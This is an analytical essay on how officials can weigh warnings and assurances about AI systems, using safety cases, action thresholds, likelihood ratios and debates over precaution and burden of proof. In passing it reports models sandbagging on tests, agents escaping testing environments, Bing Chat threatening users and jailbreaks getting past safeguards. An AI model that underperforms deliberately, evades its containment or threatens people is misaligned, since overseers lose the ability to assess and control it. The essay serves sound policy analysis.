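# Deciding Whether to Believe Claims About an AI System's Capability or Threat

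## What has to be decided, and why the evidence is disputed

Companies that build advanced AI make public statements about what their systems can do, and so do their employees, competitors, governments and outside critics. Some warn that a model can break into computer networks, could help a novice make a weapon, or might act against the people running it. Others give assurances that a model is safe to sell. Officials, company boards and customers often have to respond before anyone can check these claims, and both overreacting and underreacting are harmful.

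A *claimant* is whoever asserts that a system is dangerous or safe, and the *decision-maker* is the person or body that must decide whether to act on that claim. Acting against a system that was not dangerous is a *false alarm*, and failing to act against one that was is a *missed danger*. Views on the problem fall roughly into three camps. The first would act before there is proof. The second would demand proof and discount warnings from anyone who profits from them. The third would settle in advance which finding triggers which response, so that nobody has to improvise. Much of the disagreement is about a few quantities, such as how often claimants warn when nothing is wrong.

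### What a claim asserts

Someone who says "this model is dangerous" may be making a claim about *ability*, *conduct* or *safeguards*. An ability claim is that the system can do something harmful if someone asks or pushes it to. A conduct claim is that the system, or a person using it, will do the harmful thing. A safeguards claim is that the monitoring, refusals and access limits around the system will or won't stop the harm. Evidence for one kind of claim is often weak evidence for another, and people constantly switch between them in public arguments.

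In computer security, for example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That is good evidence of ability, but the report says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from such help. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) write in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that we may know a system can assist with certain cyber tasks and still have no estimate of how much it will add to the frequency or severity of attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that current testing consists mostly of capability assessments, which measure what a model can do rather than the risk it poses.

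Assurances divide in much the same way. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer might use in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system might cause one if unrestricted, and relies on safeguards to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system is able to cause a catastrophe but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on credible AI advisers that vouch for the system, so people must decide whether to believe the advisers.

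These arguments fail in different ways. To make an inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists routes to harm, designs tasks that stand in for those routes, trains the model on the tasks and shows that it still fails them. The argument fails if an outsider finds a route the team missed, perhaps by wrapping the model in better software. A trustworthiness argument fails if some rare input sets off misbehaviour, or if users collectively put more effort into *jailbreaks* (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) than the testers did. A rebuttal therefore has to match the claim. For example, evidence that a model refuses harmful requests gives an official almost no information about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

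Evidence about ability is also lopsided, because one success establishes that a system can do something, while any number of failures leaves open whether it can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Warnings therefore often take the form "we could not rule it out". In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because, Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers did this even though nobody had shown that the models would give such help.

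### Who makes the claims

| Claimant | What the claimant can see | What the claimant gains from being believed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, internal test results, problems during development, unreleased models | A warning can advertise a product's power or justify holding it back; an assurance clears the way to sell |
| Insider | Part of the developer's evidence, often one team's share of it | A change of course or public standing, at some risk to a career |
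| Rival developer | Its own comparable models, and the competitor's public product | Delay, or rules that fall harder on the competitor |
| Official | What the law or an agreement lets the government obtain, sometimes with secret intelligence | Authority, and cover against blame for a missed danger |
| Outside critic | The public model, published documents, any access the developer grants | Attention, funding, a preferred policy |
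| The AI system | No reliable view of its own abilities; its output draws on its training and the text in front of it | Nothing in the ordinary sense, though training may have favoured some answers over others |

Developers, in the top row, are the best-informed claimants but also among those with the most at stake. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal evaluations, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Yet the first edition of the same survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems. Insiders can partly correct for this, which is why some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers, but an insider may have seen one set of test results and not the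 set that explained it.

A company with strong reasons to exaggerate may still be right. The decision-maker needs to know whether the company would have made the same statement even if it were false.

### What the decision-maker can do

The mildest response is to keep watching. The next is to privately warn the developer or the organisations whose systems are exposed. A decision-maker can also ask for test results or for access for outside testers, and can warn the public. Stronger responses put conditions on release, such as starting with a small group of users, checking who they are, and continuously monitoring what they do. The strongest are bans on particular uses or customers, an order to suspend the model, and a permanent shutdown. A developer can take most of these steps itself, but which ones a government can take depends on its legal powers.

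If a developer offers a model only through its own online service, it can narrow or withdraw access later. If it publishes the model's weights, the trained numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it, so the decision about access has to be made before release.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that people increasingly make decisions about frontier AI safety under time pressure, using documents partly generated by AI systems. As a result, a safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system. They propose that decision-makers write down what they understand, what remains unclear, and whether the unclear parts matter. They worked through two scenarios and found that the method could be applied, but they have not yet tried its tests on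 actual decision-makers.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The wording has changed between editions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version, in which premature measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary" and waiting might "even make mitigation impossible", for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities. The 2026 wording describes the risks of acting early slightly more strongly and the risks of waiting slightly less strongly. The *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is closer to the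 earlier, starker version. It warns that clear evidence may arrive only when it is too late to use it.

The evidence comes late partly for scientific reasons. Developers train a model towards a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, that captures only part of what they want, and they cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do. Researchers usually cannot trace how a model's billions of parameters turned an input into an output. Tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks barely differed from those of more reliable models.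 In experiments, models have also performed below their ability on tests, which is called *sandbagging*.

The evidence is also disputed because developers hold it and outsiders can't recreate it. In most sciences, independent researchers try to replicate a doubtful result, but a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if the trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

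Bengio and colleagues say that market pressure and slow institutions compound the dilemma, and this seems right. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on third parties. Legislation takes years, while models improve from month to month. Some existing rules are triggered by the amount of computing power used to train a model, but developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when they run.

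Their own survey shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and describes the systems of the time as lacking the capabilities for "loss of control", meaning AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In December 2026, Régis and colleagues opened their article with incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped their testing environments. These escapes fall far short of loss of control as defined, but they are the sort of evidence a reader of the survey would have wanted. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already conceded that findings can become outdated quickly in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, when they issued an interim update to the first edition.

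The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities is now fairly robust, but evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, so it is thinnest for some of the claims with the highest stakes. The survey, whose mandate excludes policy recommendations, describes two errors but doesn't specify how much of one to accept in order to avoid the other. Working that out takes some simple arithmetic.

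### A threshold for acting

Suppose a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, in any common unit, and let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. Acting is a mistake only if the system is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding off is a mistake only if the system is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the cheaper course when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

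**p > F / (F + M)**

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and only then is "more likely than not" the right standard. If M is ten times F, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and if M is a hundred times F, it is about 1%.

Research on medical decisions has an equivalent rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the same as the formula above, with B in place of M and H in place of F. The paper adds that doctors have not widely used the model because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they actually apply. Legal theorists have also used decision theory to model standards of proof.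 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this approach to papers by Kaplan in 1968 and Cullison in 1969, and notes that critics have attacked it since Tribe in 1971.

In the medical version, B is the benefit of treatment, so M has to be the loss that acting would avert, which may be much less than the whole loss. If suspending a model would prevent only half the damage because similar models remain on sale, M is halved, and in the ten-to-one case the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, which happens when a disease is defined partly by the outcome that treatment should prevent. The equivalent mistake here is to confuse what a model can do with what it is used to do. If p is the probability that a model *can* run a serious cyberattack, M must already allow for the chance that nobody uses it that way,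 whereas if p is the probability that an attack happens, M is the damage from the attack.

Each response also has its own threshold. Suppose a missed danger does 100 units of harm and a needless shutdown does 10. A private warning does only 0.2 if it proves needless, but averts only a tenth of the harm from a real danger. Its threshold is 0.2/10.2, or about 2%. At a 5% probability of danger, the official should send the private warning and leave the model running. Shutdown becomes the better choice at just under 10%, up from 9% when a warning wasn't an option, because the warning already averts some of the harm. This fits the advice of Clymer and colleagues that regulators should tolerate lower probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation authorities do. They offer 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

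### What a warning is worth

A warning matters to the extent that it changes p. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much it should, and is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Converting p to odds, multiplying by this ratio, and converting back gives the updated probability.

Suppose an official thinks a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. The developer then warns that it is dangerous. The official thinks the developer would give this warning 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, because warnings can be good publicity even when they are false. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 19 and the probability to 3/22, or about 14%. If M, the harm from a missed danger, is ten times F, the harm from a false alarm, the threshold for acting is about 9%. The warning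 moves the probability above that threshold, so the official should now act.

Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous. The developer would warn about 45 of those 50, and also about 285 of the 950 harmless ones. That makes 330 warnings, 45 of them true. Most of the warnings would be false alarms, but acting on them would still do less harm overall than ignoring them.

If the developer warns about 80% of the harmless models instead of 30%, it still warns about 45 of the dangerous ones, but also about 760 harmless ones. The ratio drops to 1.125, and the probability after a warning is under 6%, barely higher than before the warning.

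| Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after silence | Act on the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 32% | 0.6% | Yes |
| 30% | 3 | 14% | 0.7% | Yes |
| 80% | 1.125 | 6% | 2.6% | No |

The developer behaves the same way in every row when the danger is real. The warning becomes less useful as the developer becomes more willing to issue it even when there is no danger. With these costs and this starting point, the decision flips when the false-warning rate passes about 47%, so an argument over whether to discount a company's warnings is in effect an argument over whether its false-warning rate is above or below that threshold.

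Several warnings can be much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Two unconnected claimants, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the official's probability from 5% to 32%. But if the second claimant is a minister whose only source is the developer's press release, the probability stays at 14%, where the developer's own warning left it.

### Disputed priors, unknown costs and claimants who adapt

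The 5% starting belief was arbitrary. An official who starts at 1% ends at about 3% after the warning and should hold off. One who starts at 10% was over the threshold before the warning. In this example, the warning changes the decision only for people who start between about 3% and 9%. Others can accept the same ratio and costs, reason correctly, and still find the warning irrelevant, because they start either too low for it to bring them to the threshold or already above it. Disagreement of this size is normal in the field. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 called the probability of loss of control "particularly contested", and attributed this in part to the difficulty of interpreting and extrapolating from the available evidence. Legal writers have addressed the problem of choosing a starting belief. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) offers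 an account in which judges minimise expected "justice costs". This account yields both a starting belief in guilt and a threshold for conviction, whereas the formula above yields only the threshold.

The costs are no firmer. Keep the 5% and the ratio of 3, and the warning decides the matter only if a missed danger is between about 6 and 19 times as costly as a false alarm. Below that range the official should wait despite the warning, and above it the official should have acted already. Régis and colleagues distinguish risk, where one can estimate likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where one or both estimates are unreliable, and they place many emerging AI risks under uncertainty. They favour a guide, written with the support of the Montreal institute Mila, that recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the capacity to adapt. That is sensible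 as preparation. It gives less help to an official with a warning on the desk, who has to choose something, and whose choice implies a threshold whether or not anyone writes it down. (A test that would narrow the uncertainty before the choice has a value of its own.)

Djulbegovic and colleagues let the patient decide how heavily to weigh the harms of treatment against those of the disease. No single person can make that judgment for claims about an AI model, because a false alarm mostly harms its developer and customers, while a missed danger may harm people who have never used it.

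The hardest omission to deal with is that claimants can learn the rule. The 90% and 30% warning rates describe how a developer behaves when it doesn't expect the official to act on its warnings. Once a warning reliably triggers a suspension, a rival that would profit from one has a reason to warn more often, and its rate of warnings about harmless models rises from 30% towards 80%. A developer that would suffer from the suspension has a reason to warn less often. Suppose it now warns about only 30% of its dangerous models and 10% of its harmless ones. The ratio is still 3, so a warning is as informative as before. But the developer is now silent about 35 of the 50 dangerous models instead of 5, and the chance that a model it doesn't warn about is dangerous rises from 0.7% to almost 4%.

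Economists have studied this problem as "cheap talk", messages that are free to send. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, which *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises, messages carry less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until they carry none. Later models soften this result by allowing for repeated dealings, in which a sender may be more honest to build credibility, or by penalising lies. In practice, a decision-maker can look for a *costly signal*, an act that would not be worth it to the claimant if the claim were false. A developer that warns about a profitable model and holds it back may be sending such a signal, provided that it loses more by doing so than it gains from the publicity.

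## The case for acting before danger is proved

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, arguing that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress from the state had already objected that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. In an article on "evidence-based AI policy", Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors similarly wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that required heavy commitments.

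In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to how strong the evidence must be before governments act, though they say they aren't against evidence itself. Researchers work under conditions that make some harms much easier to document than others, so a government that waits for strong evidence will keep neglecting the harms that are hard to document. It will also delay the rules that would have made those harms easier to document.

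### Why the evidence leans one way

Casper and colleagues describe six biases. The most obvious is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published an account of the decisions that led to them, and it had little to gain from doing so.

Some effects are easier to measure than others. A developer can fairly easily train a language model to stop making hostile remarks about a demographic group, and can check that it has stopped. The model may still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. Standard tests are of limited help. Ren and colleagues, in a study cited by Casper and colleagues, found that many tests of harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.

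People also tend to give more weight to harms that have happened before. Dams and oil rigs often work well for years before they fail, and engineers find those years reassuring. Casper and colleagues count nine successful launches before the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of this record.

The other biases come from who the researchers are and who pays them. Most researchers come from a handful of countries, so problems specific to, say, India's caste system get less attention. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that they invoked performance far more often than user rights or ethical principles. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) restates much of the argument and adds that, in a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked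 for large technology companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues also found that the "evidence-based" article didn't disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying the affiliations.

Take the official from the earlier example, who starts with a 5% probability that a model is dangerous, and suppose that researchers never report a danger that isn't there. If they would find and publish a real danger 90% of the time, their silence lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If they would do so only 20% of the time, their silence lowers it to about 4%. The biases are therefore a good reason to take little comfort from silence, but not a reason to raise the probability above the original 5%.

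The difference between 0.5% and 4% matters for less drastic measures. If the threshold is 9% for a shutdown and 2% for a private warning, neither figure would justify a shutdown, but 4% would justify a warning.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and harms that nobody has observed

Casper and colleagues also think industries have often called for more evidence simply to stall. They describe a "deny and delay" pattern in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To make the point, they print three unlabelled passages and ask the reader to guess the sources, which are a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the congressional letter against SB 1047.

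According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty, while research they funded privately was confirming the harm. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. A 1998 legal settlement eventually cost the companies at least $200 billion.

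Tobacco is a poor precedent for acting on a danger that nobody has yet observed. Researchers had counted the deaths from smoking, and the companies hid and disputed the count. No comparable count exists for AI systems that help someone start an epidemic or that escape their operators' control. The tobacco case does support forcing companies to reveal what they know.

Fossil fuels are a closer match, because the forecasts came before most of the damage. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and described a 25% increase in its concentration by 2000 as realistic. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. So people can know about a harm before it happens. *The California Report* gives the further example of a nuclear weapon,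 whose effects we can predict without watching one explode.

But these predictions rested on established physics, and ExxonMobil's results matched those of independent academics. Predictions about AI don't have such support. Some experts think the less well-evidenced risks are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months. Estimates of the probability also vary widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. That would be intolerable under many frameworks for governing risk. But the survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or more than a million deaths, as catastrophic. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates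 of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The definitions must explain some of the gap, but it is hard to say how much.

The cases Casper and colleagues list are a selected sample, because in all of them industry asked for delay and was wrong. To know how suspicious such a request should make us, we would also need the cases in which industry asked for delay and was right.

As Hiscott concedes, AI companies also differ from the tobacco companies in that some AI leaders publicly warn about the technology they are building. Hiscott mentions the cynical explanation that the warnings make these leaders look like the only people who can solve the problem. Even if that is right, officials dealing with AI have to worry about exaggerated danger as well as concealed danger, and the tobacco comparison only prepares them for concealment.

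### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' practical proposal withstands most of these objections because it requires so little proof. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules.

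Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives. Governments would set up institutes to study risks and evaluate systems. Developers would register their most advanced systems and document each one's basic features and intended uses. They would assess each system's risks, have an independent party do the same, and explain how they plan to reduce those risks. They would also monitor the system after release and document their security measures, computing use and shutdown procedures. The authorities would see all of this in full, the public would see a redacted version, and courts could compare a defendant's documentation with that of other developers. The other objectives are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require incident reports. By the researchers' count, as of February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine of the 15 objectives in full and five in part, while the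 United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only the one calling for a government institute.

Much of this is paperwork because companies currently have a reason to avoid it. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers, since a jury may later see an engineer's worried email. If the law requires companies to document dangers, staying ignorant is no longer the safer choice.

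Casper and colleagues acknowledge the objection that these measures would burden developers, but say the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. They also argue that the measures would lead to heavier regulation only if the information persuaded policymakers.

A process rule has a low F in the action threshold. If a government makes a company register a harmless model, the false alarm results in some unnecessary forms, so even a small probability of danger justifies the rule. This is less clearly true of independent risk assessments, which take skilled people and access to the model. Still, the two sides are closer on process rules than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report*, which in June 2025 backed whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

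None of this tells an official what to do about a particular model when the documents have arrived and are inconclusive.

### Making developers prove safety

*Shifting the burden of proof* argues that a developer should have to give positive evidence that a model is safe to a government body, or one the government approves, before deploying it. The essay objects to a view its author had heard from others in the field, that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as outside evaluators can't find anything wrong with it. The two rules differ only when testing reveals no danger, in which case the essay would still have the model wait for evidence of safety.

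| Result of testing | Evaluators must show danger | Developer must show safety |
|---|---|---|
| Testers demonstrate a serious danger | Model is held back | Model is held back |
| Testers look and find nothing | Model is released | Developer must show that the tests would have found the danger |
| Nobody has an adequate test | Model is released | Model waits |

The essay argues mainly that the possible losses, up to the permanent destruction of humanity, far outweigh the gain from having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. It also argues that tests may miss dangers, especially if a model has an incentive to hide them, and that developers have more money, expertise and access than any outside evaluator. The US Food and Drug Administration already takes this approach to drugs, requiring manufacturers to run the trials and wait for approval.

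*Taking control* (2023) makes a similar complaint about safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. If a framework depends on tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer can keep building more powerful systems until a danger appears. *Taking control* proposes prohibiting development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer provides affirmative evidence of safety.

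That wouldn't amount to a ban on weak models, because a developer can make a convincing case that a weak model is unable to do much harm. But it is hard to see how anyone could pass with the most capable models. *Shifting the burden of proof* says there are no concrete answers yet about what evidence would show a model to be safe beyond reasonable doubt. One criterion it suggests is a full or nearly full understanding of how the model makes decisions, which researchers don't have.

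A numerical standard doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a regulator would accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. It takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A drug company can enrol 3,000 patients, but an AI developer can't repeat a model's release 3,000 times to measure how often it causes a catastrophe. The developer has to argue from indirect evidence, and the regulator has to decide how much of it to accept.

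Defenders of the burden disagree about how strict it should be. *Taking control* accepts that companies building sufficiently dangerous systems may have to find new approaches before they can satisfy a regulator. *Affirmative safety* (2024) asks only that developers keep certain risks below thresholds the regulator sets, and it counts evidence about how a company operates as well as technical evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the burden could encourage developers to release models in phases, which would make oversight more reliable. A lenient enough version is clearly not a ban, but it gives up some of the protection that moving the burden was meant to provide.

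For the most capable models, then, the strict version is in practice a moratorium of unknown length. That might be the right policy, but its supporters should defend it as a moratorium. Comparing it to drug approval makes it sound milder than it is, because drug companies know what they have to do to get approved.

### Ruin, and whether precaution forbids everything

Only a very large harm could justify a moratorium on those terms. The usual argument for one is the *precautionary principle*, which comes in several strengths. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version came out of the 1998 Wingspread conference, which brought together around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia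 of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. This version puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. For example, suspending an AI model that finds software flaws takes it away from both attackers and the people who repair flaws. Sunstein thinks the principle only seems to give guidance because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry about whatever comes easily to mind. Interested parties can exploit this, as when European farmers appealed to precaution against American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

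The best reply is to apply the principle to far fewer things. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) reserves it for "ruin", meaning total and irreversible loss, such as human extinction. The harm must be able to spread through the whole system, and scientists must be unable to establish safety with near-certainty. Taleb and his colleagues expect such harms in "fat-tailed" domains, where a single event can outweigh all the others combined. For everything else, they recommend weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way. Crossing the road doesn't qualify as a risk of ruin, because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to others. Small-scale nuclear power doesn't qualify either, because its dangers are local and well studied. They think genetically modified crops do, because the crops can spread uncontrollably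 and breed with wild plants.

Part of the argument for treating ruin differently from other harms is that repeated risks add up. If an activity carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time, the chance of at least one disaster after n repetitions is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 63% after 10,000 repetitions and over 99% after 50,000. This assumes the risk stays roughly constant. If better safeguards halved the risk after each repetition, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 2 in 10,000.

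They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite. In the formula from the previous section, an infinite M lowers the action threshold to zero, so any real possibility of ruin requires action.

Taleb and colleagues say that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. This is a good answer when only one of the options could lead to ruin, but not when both could. Suppose that halting a careful developer slightly raises the chance that a careless one builds the dangerous system first. Then both options have infinite expected harm, so the formula can't rank them and the official has to go back to comparing probabilities. Taleb and colleagues also warn against adding new interventions to ward off a threat, and prefer to remove the activity that causes it. That favours not building a dangerous system over building another one to defend against it, but it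 doesn't settle what to do if only some developers will stop.

Sunstein later accepted narrower principles of this kind. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he says that when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, and that possible catastrophes justify special precautions against the worst case. He and Taleb and colleagues still differ, largely over how much to pay for precaution. An option is worth buying only up to some finite cost, whereas Taleb and colleagues hold that no benefit can outweigh a real chance of ruin.

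Most claims about dangerous AI fall outside the restricted principle. A model that breaks into computer networks could do enormous damage, but people can repair networks. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but that alone doesn't make it ruinous. The principle might cover a system that permanently escaped human control, or one that helped somebody make a pathogen capable of ending civilisation. Claims about such systems also have the least evidence behind them, and a claimant who wants action has a reason to call a danger ruinous, because its probability then seems irrelevant. Taleb and colleagues do require the risk to be "genuine", and they accept that some risks are practically zero, but deciding which kind a given warning describes still takes evidence.

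## The case for demanding proof and discounting interested warnings

Officials assessing the gravest dangers often have little to go on except someone's estimate of a probability, and that person may work for a company that sells AI. Sceptics raise two independent objections. They think that such estimates are too unreliable to base policy on and that the companies profit from sounding alarmed.

### Probabilities without a track record

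In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. Forecasters cannot estimate these probabilities by counting similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, because history offers no set of cases similar enough to the arrival of very capable AI. They also cannot calculate them from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, because no such theory exists for AI. They therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting figures as little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

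People trust judgement when the judge has a good record. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a thousand different days, and it rains on about 300 of them, people have reason to trust the forecaster's percentages. Nobody can build a record like that on human extinction. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and the ten years pass without one. The first expert had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second had given it 99%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two should now favour the second by only 52% to 48%.

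A forecaster's record on other questions is of limited help in judging their estimate of AI risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions about politics and economics, gave 0.38%. But superforecasters' skill may not carry over to an event that is distant, unprecedented and perhaps very improbable.

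The answers also seem to depend on the wording. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but gave 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined.

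Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that burdensome restrictions need a justification citizens could accept, and that officials don't have one if their case depends on an estimate that other reasonable experts put ten times lower.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 partly belongs in this camp, where people often place it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on an analysis of how AI systems were actually developing. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

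All this is a strong argument against putting a figure such as 10% into a cost-benefit calculation and trusting the result. It is a much weaker argument for doing nothing, because an estimate of nearly zero has no better record behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want from process rules. Their argument also doesn't apply to claims that engineers can test, such as whether a model can break into a particular network.

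### What a developer gains from sounding dangerous

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can afford the lawyers and testers that a licensing system would require, but a start-up may not be able to, so rules that look like a burden can benefit the large company. In an opinion column, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) adds that Anthropic sells closed models and that its warnings cast suspicion on freely downloadable competitors.

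A company may also gain publicity from its warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not sell its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The computer scientist Cal Newport thought journalists had fallen for a product launch, and in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* he concluded that we should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone can independently verify them.

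Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further in September 2026 and called the safety fears "made up". Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* points out that Nvidia also has an interest, because it earns enormous profits from the growth that a slowdown would interrupt. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its motives should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason. Discounting both leaves the official with roughly the same view as before and doesn't show that there is no danger.

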